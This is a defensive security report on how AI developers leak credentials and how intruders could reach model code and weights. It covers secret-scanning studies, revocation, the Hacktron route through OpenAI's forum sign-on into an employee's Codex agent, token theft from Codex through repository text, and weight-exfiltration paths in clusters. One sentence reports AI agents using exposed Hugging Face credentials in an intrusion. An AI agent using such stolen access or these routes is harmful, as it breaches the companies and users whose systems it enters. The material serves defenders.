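A remote desktop, which shows a data-centre computer in a window on an employee's laptop, is more convenient than a separate machine. It keeps files and keys off the laptop, but malware on the laptop can still record what the employee types and sees, and may be able to control the remote session. A remote desktop is a reasonable choice for everyday research code, but people who can copy model weights or grant access to them should use a separate machine.

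Most researchers can't work that way, because they need to run new code and try new tools. They are better off with an ordinary managed laptop, short-lived keys and no standing access to weights. Malware may still steal a day's worth of Ruth's code and messages, but it would not find a permanent key to the checkpoints.

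## Finding and revoking keys leaked in code, datasets and model hubs

An intruder can get a key without malware if its owner has published it. Suppose Ruth writes a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and types her model-hub token into the first line so that the notebook can download a model. When her team publishes the notebook with a paper a few months later, anyone who reads it can use the token to access the hub as Ruth.

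### How keys become public

Configuration files cause many similar leaks. Programmers often keep keys in a configuration file next to the code, and one careless command can add the whole folder to a public repository. Coding agents have introduced a new kind of configuration file, which lists the outside tools an agent may use. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, counted 24,008 different secrets in public files of this kind in 2025, of which at least 2,117 worked. The setup guides for some popular tools show users how to put the key directly in the file.

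A repository keeps every earlier version of its files. If Ruth deletes the key tomorrow, today's version will still contain it, and so will every fork (a copy someone else made). Keys can also survive in build logs and even in deleted forks.

Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can spread a leaked key to many apps. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied apps on three model hubs. In the image of an official app from Replicate, one of the hubs, they found a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account. The same token appeared in the images of 76 other apps.

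Some keys enter a product only when a build tool assembles it for release. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the pages of about 10 million websites. Of the keys it found in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles produced by such tools. A company that scans only its source code could miss these, so it should also scan the finished product.

Staff also publish work keys on their personal accounts, which a company's scanners may not cover. People who share datasets sometimes expose more storage than they intended, including files that contain keys.

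### Why deleting the file doesn't help

Anyone who has copied a leaked key can use it until it is revoked, but many owners only delete the file that exposed it. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys to 14 services and emailed the websites responsible. Within two weeks, the number of visible keys had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%.

After six months, the number of visible keys had risen again, from 706 to 1,019, probably because some owners had accidentally republished them. The number of working keys had continued to fall, from 865 to 660. Some owners may have left a key active because it gave access to nothing sensitive, or because several programs depended on it.

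Leaked keys can keep working for years if their owners aren't warned. GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The figure had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of the keys that still worked then stopped working during 2025.

### How scanners recognise a key

Scanners mostly look for known patterns. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix or give them an unusual structure, which makes them easy to recognise. In the website study, 85% of the strings that matched Telegram's pattern were working keys. The pattern for GitHub tokens matched any string of 40 hexadecimal digits, which are common on websites, and only 119 of the 1.9 million matches were working tokens.

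Scanners that search for known key patterns miss keys from providers whose patterns haven't been added yet. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 keys it found in 2025 for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as an example of this delay. Scanners can also miss keys that they do have patterns for, depending on the surrounding text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested keys followed by each of 16 characters that are common in real code, and Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, missed keys followed by eight of them. TruffleHog, another scanner, found no Amazon cloud key identifiers on their own but found all of them when the matching secret was in the same file. Requiring both halves avoids false alarms, since neither works alone, but a programmer may keep them in separate files.

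A randomness test can find keys with no known pattern. It usually measures entropy, calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string. A string of identical letters scores zero, and a long random string of hexadecimal digits scores close to the maximum of four bits per character. But a file's checksum looks as random as a key, and a password that someone made up may not look random at all, so scanners also consider context, such as whether the string follows the word "password". GitGuardian links 35% of critical incidents to secrets that only these generic tests detect.

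A scanner can test whether a key still works by sending it to the provider with a harmless request, such as asking which account it belongs to. But each provider needs a separate check, and an outside scanner can't test keys to a company's internal systems. According to GitGuardian, companies that prioritize only keys they can verify overlook 46% of critical secrets. A successful check also doesn't show how much access the key gives.

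Scanners differ in how many leaked keys they find and how many of their reports are false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools. GitHub's scanner was right in 75% of its reports but found only 6% of the secrets. Gitleaks found at least 86%, but more than half of its reports were false alarms. The tools have changed since then, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing one now.

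Language models might reduce false alarms from secret scanners, as *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. An AI developer could run such a model on its own machines so that code containing keys isn't sent to another company. It should also add patterns to its scanner for the keys it issues itself, because general scanners may not detect them.

### What the searches found

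In 2025, the security company Wiz looked for leaked secrets at the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic. The search, described in Wiz's *Exposure Report*, covered repository histories, deleted forks, build logs and the public accounts of staff and contributors. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify.

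Wiz's figure counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as a company that exposed its models. Wiz also sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. Size alone did not determine which companies leaked secrets. One company with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub leaked a secret, while another with 60 repositories and 28 members leaked none.

In November 2023, Lasso Security, another security company, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that the company found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Hugging Face's own identity check confirmed that each token worked and listed its permissions, so the result is more informative than a count of matching strings, although the data are three years old.

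GitGuardian's yearly count is much larger but harder to interpret. The company found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such a count depends on which secrets the vendor's tools detect and how they treat duplicates, so it is not a census.

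About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Part of that increase may come from the many AI-specific detectors GitGuardian added during the year. Over the year, commits written with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average commit. They were also about twice as long for much of the year, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December, their rate per commit had fallen to that of human-written commits.

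GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People are probably less careful when they expect only colleagues to read the code. An intruder who gets into the repositories with someone else's key can read those secrets too.

Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. A scanner found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, or about 0.5% of the total. Most were in source code on Hugging Face, even though the hub uses TruffleHog to look for leaked secrets.

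The researchers also flagged 936 Hugging Face apps that appeared to print keys in logs anyone could read, even though their developers had kept the keys out of the code, as the hub recommends. They checked 500 of these apps by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. If the rest are similar, about 176 of the 936 apps leaked a key this way.

| Search | Where | Result | Evidence that the keys were real |
|---|---|---|---|
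| Lanyado, 2023 | GitHub and Hugging Face | 1,681 Hugging Face tokens | Hugging Face accepted them |
| Wiz, 2025 | GitHub accounts of leading AI companies and their staff | Leaks at 65% of companies | Wiz verified them |
| GitGuardian, 2025 | Public GitHub commits | 28.6 million new secrets | Scanner match; live checks for some |
| Gu and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Apps on three model hubs | 3,418 tokens | Scanner match |
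| Demir and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 million websites | 1,748 keys to 14 services | The services accepted them |

### Querying, downloading and replacing a model

What each leaked key allows matters more to an AI developer than how many keys leak. If a key only allows queries, an intruder can use the model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. A key that allows downloads of the weights lets the intruder copy the model itself. If the key allows changes, the intruder can replace the weights with an altered version that other people then use.

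According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a technical employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leaked a key by publishing it in a GitHub repository. The key could query at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot and models that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian's automated system warned the employee on March 2, 2025. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The company told GitGuardian to use its bug bounty programme, and the repository disappeared a few hours later. GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, said an attacker could use such access to alter the model or try to plant code in the supply chain. The reported permissions don't show that the key could change a model, but someone could have used it to query the models about their training data or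 collect answers to train an imitation.

In its 2025 search, Wiz found that a Hugging Face token from an unnamed AI company, left in a deleted fork, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. Lanyado reports that attackers could have used the tokens found in the 2023 search to steal more than 10,000 private models.

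Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. The tokens gave full control over the pages from which Meta distributed Llama 2, and over those of the groups behind the Bloom and Pythia models. Lanyado demonstrated this by creating an empty model page under Meta's name. A criminal could have replaced models that people had downloaded millions of times. Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens on the day they were warned.

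Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link to the company's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives anyone who has the link the permissions its creator chose. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that this token opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and allowed visitors to read, change or delete files.

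The account contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. An intruder could also have used the public models to infect the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page, because loading a model in that file format can run code.

The researchers published the link on July 20, 2020. When it expired in October 2021, they renewed it until 2051. Wiz reported the problem on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later, almost three years after it was published. Microsoft's administrators could easily have overlooked the link because Azure, the company's cloud service, keeps no record when someone creates the kind of token the link contained.

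In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting apps. Developers can store keys there separately from their public code, and the company suspected that someone had reached some of these keys. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them, notified the affected users and hired outside investigators.

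Nobody has established publicly what the keys exposed in Hugging Face Spaces gave access to. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that the secrets included tokens and API keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took every secret or used any of them. Hugging Face could cancel its own tokens, but only the users or other providers could cancel keys to other services. A secrets store prevents many accidental leaks, but it also puts many keys in one place.

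In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had used publicly exposed credentials of Hugging Face users in an intrusion at Hugging Face that July.

| What the key allows | Example | What remains after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | xAI, 2025 | Answers the intruder has collected |
| Downloading weights | The unnamed company in Wiz's 2025 search | Any copies, which work indefinitely |
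| Replacing weights | Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia pages, 2023; Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Any altered files, until someone finds and replaces them |

### Blocking keys before publication

The best time to catch a key is before it leaves the laptop. A scanner on the laptop can check each commit, but it has to be on every machine, and employees can usually switch it off. A scanner on the repository server is harder to avoid and covers coding agents as well as people, but it catches the key only after it has left the laptop. A company should use both, and should still search for leaks afterwards because neither scanner covers a personal account on a personal computer.

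False alarms limit how strict the block can be. Suppose 1,000 of an AI developer's staff each make ten commits a day, and the scanner wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 100 a day. At two minutes each, this takes up little more than three hours of staff time a day, but people will soon learn to override the warning without reading it. It makes sense to block only strings with a distinctive pattern and send the less certain ones to a reviewer.

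### Searching history and staff accounts

Scanning only the current files is quick but misses keys in old versions. A full search covers every repository's history, as well as forks, build logs, container images and published datasets. It takes longer and finds many keys that no longer work, but a company needs to do it only once if it then scans every addition. The company should also search chat and project-tracking tools, because 28% of the internal incidents in GitGuardian's data occurred entirely outside code.

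Checking employees' personal accounts for leaked keys raises more privacy concerns. The company can ask staff to register their public accounts, which respects their privacy but misses anyone who forgets. It can find more accounts by looking for them itself, as Wiz did, but this may feel like surveillance. A reasonable compromise is to search only public material, and only for keys, and to tell staff in advance. Wiz also recommends that employees keep personal projects separate from work and choose a GitHub username that doesn't reveal their employer.

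Outsiders will find some leaks first, and they need somewhere to report them. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no response, and in the website study, 58% of the warning emails bounced. A company can list a monitored security address on its website for very little money. Staff should also forward any such warning to the security team, because an automated alert may go only to the person who made the mistake, as in the xAI case.

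### Revoking the key and checking its use

Revoking a key immediately can break every program that relies on it, which is one reason companies put it off. They can instead issue a new key, move each program over and then revoke the old one, but the leaked key keeps working in the meantime. For a key found only in an internal repository, a day's delay may be acceptable. If a key to model weights has been public, the developer should revoke it at once. An overnight training job that relies on the key might then lose the few hours of training since its last checkpoint, but this is a small loss compared with having the model stolen.

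Providers can speed up the revocation of leaked keys. GitHub revokes its own tokens when someone publishes them in a public repository, according to Lanyado. Hugging Face lets anyone who has a leaked token revoke it without signing in, so a researcher who finds one doesn't have to wait for its owner. The shared link in the Microsoft case was harder to revoke, because the owner had to replace the storage account's main key, which also disabled every other link made with that key.

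Next, the developer should find out whether anyone used the key. The search has to start from the date the key was published, because it may have been public long before anyone noticed. For the Microsoft link, that would have meant searching almost three years of records, and Azure records the use of such links only if the customer turns on logging for each storage account, at extra cost. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to review recent activity on their accounts as well as rotate their tokens.

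If records of a leaked key's use are missing, the developer should treat any weights the key could download as copied. If the key allowed changes, the developer should compare every model file with a trusted copy and replace any that differ. If the key could only query models, billing records may still show unusual use.

### Replacing it with a short-lived, narrow key

A replacement key with the same permissions and no expiry date would recreate the original problem. The developer can give the new key fewer permissions, a shorter lifetime or both.

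| Replacement | What a leaked copy opens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same permissions, no end date | Everything, until someone revokes it | None at first |
| Named models only, no end date | Those models, until someone revokes it | Working out what each program needs |
| Same permissions, one hour | Everything, for up to an hour | Running a service that issues keys |
| Named models only, one hour | Those models, for up to an hour | Both |

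Limiting what a key can access is usually the easier change. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes tokens that any user can create and limit to selected models or datasets. Ruth's notebook needed to read one model, so a token limited to that model would have been enough. If the model was public, leaking that token would have exposed almost nothing.

Short-lived keys need more preparation. Ruth's overnight job has to renew its key without her, which could work as follows:

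1. The cluster gives the job a signed statement of which project it belongs to.
2. The job sends the statement to a service that issues keys.
3. The service checks the signature and looks up what that project may use.
4. It issues a key that can write to one folder for an hour.
5. The job repeats the request before the hour ends.

If a service issues short-lived keys to each job, developers don't need to put a long-lived storage key in the code, settings file or container image. But that service becomes a valuable target, and a mistake in its rules could give many jobs too much access. Hugging Face offers tools for issuing limited tokens automatically, but only on its Enterprise plan and above.

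The xAI key gave access to at least 60 models for at least 59 days after the first warning, an exposure of at least 3,540 model-days. A key that gave access to one model for an hour would have exposed about 0.04 model-days. But an hour can be long enough to copy a model, since 200 gigabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

A developer can test its whole procedure for finding and revoking leaked keys by publishing a harmless key from an employee's personal account, with that employee's consent, and measuring how long the key keeps working. The developer should repeat the test with each type of key it uses, because a scanner that catches a cloud key within a minute may not recognise a model-hub token.

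## Tracing what one stolen account can open

The damage from a stolen account depends on what it gives access to, and even the account's owner may not know how far that access extends. In July 2026, three security researchers started at OpenAI's public help forum and reached the company's internal code in under 72 hours, without deceiving any employees. Most of their steps used connections that someone had set up for convenience.

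### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work at Hacktron AI, a security startup. Writing under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe a route with four steps:

1. The forum runs on Discourse, another company's software. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers used a flaw in it to take control of the forum's server.
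2. People sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A fault in OpenAI's single sign-on meant that control of the forum also gave access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, including OpenAI employees.
3. A ChatGPT account also opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub.
4. The researchers told that employee's Codex to propose a change to OpenAI's main internal repository.

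The researchers found login tokens on the forum's server and were surprised that they also worked at ChatGPT, according to *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The employee didn't have to click a link or type a password. Security keys would probably not have helped, because the sign-ins had already succeeded.

Repairing the forum would not have fixed the sign-on fault. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, points out that an intruder in any other service on the same sign-on path would have got the same result.

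The researchers' change was a harmless pull request (a proposed edit that others can accept or reject) that would have added the team's name and social media links to a documentation file, according to 张 in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*. Nobody accepted it. The researchers stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on July 25. They believed they could also have reached Slack and email through employees' connected accounts, but they didn't try.

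It's less clear how much the researchers read. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they didn't examine the source code, whereas 张 says they read files through ChatGPT. OpenAI said its own review found limited reading of code changes and of metadata from private repositories. These accounts may be compatible, since an agent normally has to read part of a repository before proposing a change.

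*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that the repository holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". People familiar with OpenAI's systems said it should not contain model weights. So the route led to what RAND calls research insights. The researchers didn't look for a way to continue from there to the weights, so it is unknown whether one existed.

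The test was only partly authorised. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded the forum. The researchers filed their first report on the morning of July 25, then took over the employee's account that afternoon to show how serious the problem was. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report. It also revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

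On September 1, OpenAI paid the team $6,500 and specified that the award was for the sign-on fault, not for the work against Discourse. Trent considers the sum far too small for access that a hostile buyer would have valued much more. A bounty doesn't have to match what such a buyer would pay, because selling the access would be a crime and reporting it brings publicity as well as money. But a low bounty may lead skilled researchers to look for flaws elsewhere.

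The team were specialists who had been studying AI companies for months, although Pedhapati modestly described them as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex. Their resources were much closer to those of OC2, RAND's class of professional opportunists, than to a state's. According to Trent, Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI use for its entire campaign, which targeted software with the same kind of flaw at several large companies.

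OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that a security audit had found some serious problems and that the company had fixed them. 张 reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work after this case and the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Connected apps and agents

A connected app can expose a company's data if intruders break into the app's vendor.

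Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, is the best-known example. Drift's customers had authorised it to use their accounts at other services, notably Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records. In August 2025, intruders stole the tokens Drift kept for these connections and used them to read the customers' data. The theft led to compromises at more than 700 organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*.

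A customer with perfect sign-in security would still have been exposed, because the stolen tokens carried permission it had already granted. It could, however, have limited how much data Drift was allowed to read and removed old connections. An AI developer's staff may create similar risks by connecting meeting recorders, document tools and coding agents from outside vendors.

Coding agents can also change things. When Codex starts a task, it copies the repository into an isolated environment and identifies itself to GitHub with a short-lived OAuth token (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to SC Media, these tokens carry high permissions by default so that the agent can act for its user.

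The security company BeyondTrust discovered that a fault in how Codex handled text from a repository could expose those tokens. Its researchers automated the attack to collect tokens from several people working on the same repository and use them before they expired. BeyondTrust reported the problems to OpenAI in late December 2025, and OpenAI fixed them all.

The tokens' short lifetime made BeyondTrust's attack harder but didn't prevent it. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have hindered Hacktron's researchers, who didn't need to copy a GitHub token. They controlled the employee's account, so they could instruct Codex to act through its own connection. To limit this kind of intrusion, a company has to restrict what the agent may do or make it harder to use the agent with a stolen session, for instance by requiring a touch of the security key whenever someone opens the agent from a new device.

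### Drawing the map

A company can find these routes before an intruder does by drawing an account's connections as a graph. Each login, app or store is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means whoever controls the first can open the second without further proof of identity.

Suppose that Ruth's employer has a public help forum and the same sign-on fault as OpenAI. Ruth once answered a question there. Her connections might look like this:

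| An intruder who controls | Can also open | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Forum login | Coding agent's account | The same token works at both |
| Coding agent's account | Code repository | Ruth connected it |
| Coding agent's account | Chat | Ruth connected it |
| Coding agent's account | Shared documents | Ruth connected them, and her research group can read them |
| Code repository | Build system | It automatically runs any change proposed to Ruth's two projects |
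| Code repository | Dataset storage | An old settings file contains a key |
| Chat | Dataset storage | A colleague once pasted the same key |
| Chat | Experiment tracker | A colleague once pasted a password |
| Build system | Internal package store | It publishes packages there |
| Build system | Test cluster | It runs tests there |

An analyst can find everything the forum login can reach by listing the login, adding whatever its arrows lead to, and repeating this for each new item until nothing new appears. The first round adds the agent's account, and the second adds the repository, chat and documents. The third adds the build system, dataset storage and experiment tracker, and the fourth adds the package store and test cluster. The login can therefore open nine things besides the help forum.

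The value of a cut is the difference between what an intruder can reach with the arrow in place and without it. This has to be worked out again for each starting point:

| Change | Items reachable from the forum login | Items reachable from the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Make forum tokens work only at the forum | 0 | 8 |
| Disconnect the repository from the agent | 5 | 4 |
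| Run builds only after a colleague approves the change | 6 | 5 |
| Disconnect the chat from the agent | 7 | 6 |
| Revoke the dataset key | 8 | 7 |
| Delete the dataset key from the settings file only | 9 | 8 |

Separating the forum's login from the agent's removes the entire route and causes employees almost no inconvenience. It's the best way to block an intruder who starts at the forum, and Trent recommends the same separation for OpenAI. But it doesn't stop an infostealer from copying the agent account's session from Ruth's laptop.

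If the intruder starts with the agent's account, disconnecting the repository removes four of the eight items but would make a coding agent nearly useless. Requiring approval before builds run removes three and lets the agent keep working. Deleting the dataset key from the settings file achieves nothing on its own, because the same key is in the chat.

Counting the items an account can reach treats meeting notes as equal to the research code, so a company should weight each item by the harm its theft would do. If the repository counts as 10 and everything else as 1, the agent's account can reach a total of 17. Disconnecting the repository then removes 13 of the 17, while requiring approval for builds still removes only 3. Requiring approval is a good defence against sabotage but a poor one against a thief who wants to read the code.

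### Finding the arrows

The identity service can list most of Ruth's logins and group memberships. One group can belong to another, so Ruth may have inherited access that nobody meant to give her. Some connected apps appear only in the settings of the service they connect to. The searches for leaked secrets find the keys in files and messages.

Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, advises companies to start with the credential a coding agent uses, not with the agent itself (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). His questions include whose identity the credential represents, which repositories it can read and change, and whether it can alter automated workflows, read secrets or reach other systems. He suggests that a company that can't answer quickly should probably fix that first.

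Administrators have to check real access as well as the settings. They can create a test account with Ruth's memberships and connections, then try to follow each arrow from a clean machine. This would show whether a token from one service works at another, a fault that would not appear in any list of permissions. The testers should stop at the first proof of access, as Hacktron did, and use marked dummy files where they can.

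If mapping an account by hand takes four hours, mapping 3,000 accounts would take 12,000 hours, or six to seven years of work for one person. Mapping one typical account for each of 30 job roles would take 120 hours. This sample would miss unusual connections, so the company should also map administrators' accounts and the accounts with the most connected apps, and use software to collect the remaining connections.

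The map also goes out of date whenever someone connects an app or joins a group. Unused connections are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can record which outside tools an agent uses and which network requests the company's rules allow or block. A company could compare these records with the list of connections and disconnect anything idle for, say, 30 days. Ruth would sometimes have to reconnect a tool, which takes a minute or two.

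### Reading, proposing and merging

Hacktron's pull request showed that the employee's account could propose changes to the repository, but not that it could merge them into the shared code. Companies can require changes to pass automatic tests and get approval from the people responsible for that part of the code before they are merged. These rules limit what an intruder can change but, as Plumb notes, not what the account can see.

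An intruder who only reads files can do an AI developer more harm than one who changes them. Engineers can undo a malicious edit once they find it, but they can't take back a training technique that a competitor has copied. Write access is still dangerous because other machines may run the changed code. If a build system runs proposed changes automatically, as in Ruth's case, an intruder may get further even if nobody merges them.

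OpenAI keeps much of its code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742, which gives a rough idea of how much work goes through the repository. A monorepo lets engineers change several connected projects at once and lets a coding agent see how those projects depend on each other.

Monorepos also concentrate risk. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Plumb that a monorepo can become a "monolithic target" when one identity has broad access. GitHub lets a company limit an app to selected repositories and gives the app tokens that expire after an hour. But a monorepo counts as one repository, so these limits can't restrict an app to certain folders within it.

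A developer could move its most valuable techniques to a separate repository that fewer people can read. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked in a given year (an invented rate), independently of the others. If 1,000 people can read the code, the chance that at least one of their accounts is hijacked that year is 1 − 0.995^1000, or over 99%. If only 40 people can read it, the chance is about 18%. The figure for 40 people would be higher in practice, because an intruder who wanted that code would concentrate on them.

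Splitting code into separate repositories doesn't help if the same people can still read all of them. GitHub's own code was already in thousands of repositories when TeamPCP stole about 3,800 of them. A company should therefore count how many repositories an ordinary account can open rather than how many the company has.

Separate repositories also make code harder to maintain. An engineer who changes something that both repositories use has to make two coordinated changes, and someone without access to the second repository may break it without noticing. The split is therefore worthwhile for a small body of code that would be valuable to a competitor, but probably not for ordinary tools.

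### How much access an agent needs

Coding agents often inherit their user's permissions, as Ruth's does. Avakian recommends giving agents their own identities wherever possible, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest repository permissions that will work.

The argument for giving agents broader access is that they have become central to how AI developers work. OpenAI reports that over 92% of its technical staff use Codex, that Codex reviews every internal pull request, and that engineers who use it merge about 70% more of them. One OpenAI engineer reported saving 30 minutes of work with a five-minute prompt, and another described a task that ran for about 12 hours. An agent on a task that long could lose most of that time if it had to stop overnight for permission to read another folder.

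OpenAI sells Codex, and the 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it compares users with non-users, the comparison group is under 8% of technical staff, who may do different work. More merged changes also don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. But even a much smaller gain would be worth a lot to a company racing its competitors, so a rule that made agents much less useful would be hard to keep.

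Narrower access may be a modest burden in comparison. If 1,000 engineers each spent five minutes a day requesting or approving access for their agents, the company would lose about 83 hours a day, or 1% of their working time. It could reduce this by giving agents automatic access to ordinary code and requiring approval only for sensitive repositories. For an overnight task, Ruth could approve the repositories in advance, and the permission would end when the task did.

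None of this evidence measures how much of an agent's productivity depends on reading the whole codebase. A developer could find out by giving several teams narrower access for a month and comparing their finished work, waiting time and requests for exceptions with those of similar teams that keep full access. If the agents rarely ask for anything outside their own projects, the developer can remove much of an intruder's reach with little loss of productivity. If they ask constantly, it should first move the most sensitive code out of the shared repository and leave broad access to the rest.

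## Keeping a researcher's account from reaching the weights

Although many people need to read research code for their work, hardly anyone needs to read a file of weights. A researcher like Ruth usually wants to train a model, test it or ask it questions, and the cluster can do all this without giving her the file. How far a thief gets with her account therefore depends mostly on how her employer has set up its storage and jobs. The thief could take the whole model from an open cluster in about 15 minutes, but the account alone would probably not be enough to get it from a well-sealed one.

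### Where the copies are

A developer has many copies of a large model. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours produces 540 copies if nobody deletes any, and the last few dozen are probably almost as good as the finished model. Researchers also take copies from shared storage to start new experiments. Evaluation jobs, which test what a model can do, load a copy onto the test machines and may leave it on a disk. Inference servers, which answer queries from customers and staff, hold the weights in memory. A popular model needs many of these servers, and some may be in other companies' data centres.

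A thief's options depend on the account's access to a copy of the weights. If the account can read the file, the thief can copy the model and keep it. An account that can run code on a machine holding the weights may be almost as useful, because the code can read the weights and send them out without openly copying the file. RAND points out that someone could repeatedly call a function that returns a single weight until they had the whole model. If the account can only query the model, the thief gets only its answers and loses access when the developer closes the account.

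### One stolen account in three clusters

Suppose malware on Ruth's laptop has given an intruder her cluster session, which can submit jobs, but not her security key. The target is a one-terabyte model, with one trillion parameters at one byte each. The three clusters are invented.

**Open research cluster.** Any of the developer's 1,000 researchers can read the shared storage. Using Ruth's account, the intruder finds the latest checkpoint and copies it to an outside server. Copying takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Nothing in the cluster prevents this, because Ruth is allowed to read the file.

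**Role-restricted storage.** Only 40 people can read the weights, each with a temporary grant that a colleague has to approve. Ruth has no grant, so the intruder can't read the weights directly from her account. The intruder then tries to reach them through her jobs. The service account that saves checkpoints also has to read them, because a job that crashes must restart from the last checkpoint. If Ruth can run any code under that service account, the intruder can submit a job that reads the checkpoint and sends it out.

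The developer can close this route by letting only reviewed training code use that service account and running Ruth's other jobs under one with less access. The intruder would then have to request a grant in Ruth's name, which requires a touch of her security key and a colleague's approval, so the hijacked account alone would not reach the weights. But if Ruth already had a grant that day, the intruder could copy the model in 13 minutes, as in the open cluster.

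In a sealed system, nobody can read the raw file, even with a grant. Ruth's grant lets her send experiments to the machines that hold the weights and get back up to one gigabyte of results a month. An intruder who takes over her session in the middle of an experiment can query the model and use up her allowance, but can do no more than she could. Copying the whole model at that rate would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. To get the file, the intruder would have to find a flaw in the code that enforces these rules or change that code, and two other engineers must approve any change.

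### Jobs with more access than their owners

*ModeLeak* (2024) describes two weaknesses that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in Vertex AI, Google's commercial platform for training and running models. The team showed that a user who was allowed to start a custom training job could reach all the data services in the project, because the job ran under a service account that had far more access than the user.

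The other weakness involved a poisoned model like one a company might download from a public site. After deploying one in its own test project, the team could copy the other models deployed there, including adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. The platform's menu didn't let users export such models, but the service account could read the storage that held them. Google has fixed both weaknesses.

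Similar problems have turned up since. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a flaw in the software developers use to work with Vertex AI could expose other models in the same Google-managed project, including one complete with its trained weights. The attack worked only if the developer relied on a default storage location that didn't yet exist in that region. Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google released an initial fix on March 31. Unit 42 separately showed how an AI agent on the platform could endanger a customer's entire cloud environment. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses, but this helps only customers who read it and check their settings.

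The leading developers don't necessarily use such platforms for their most valuable models. But any cluster that runs jobs under shared service accounts can have the same problem, and a list of people who can read the weights won't reveal it. To check, a developer can put a dummy file among the real checkpoints, submit a job from an ordinary test account, and record every folder the job can open.

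### Fewer copies and fewer readers

The cheapest control is to delete copies. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint from the 90-day run would leave 54 instead of 540 and save 486 terabytes of storage, but researchers who study how a model changes during training would lose some detail. The developer can also run evaluations on machines that already hold a copy of the weights, though teams may then have to queue for those machines.

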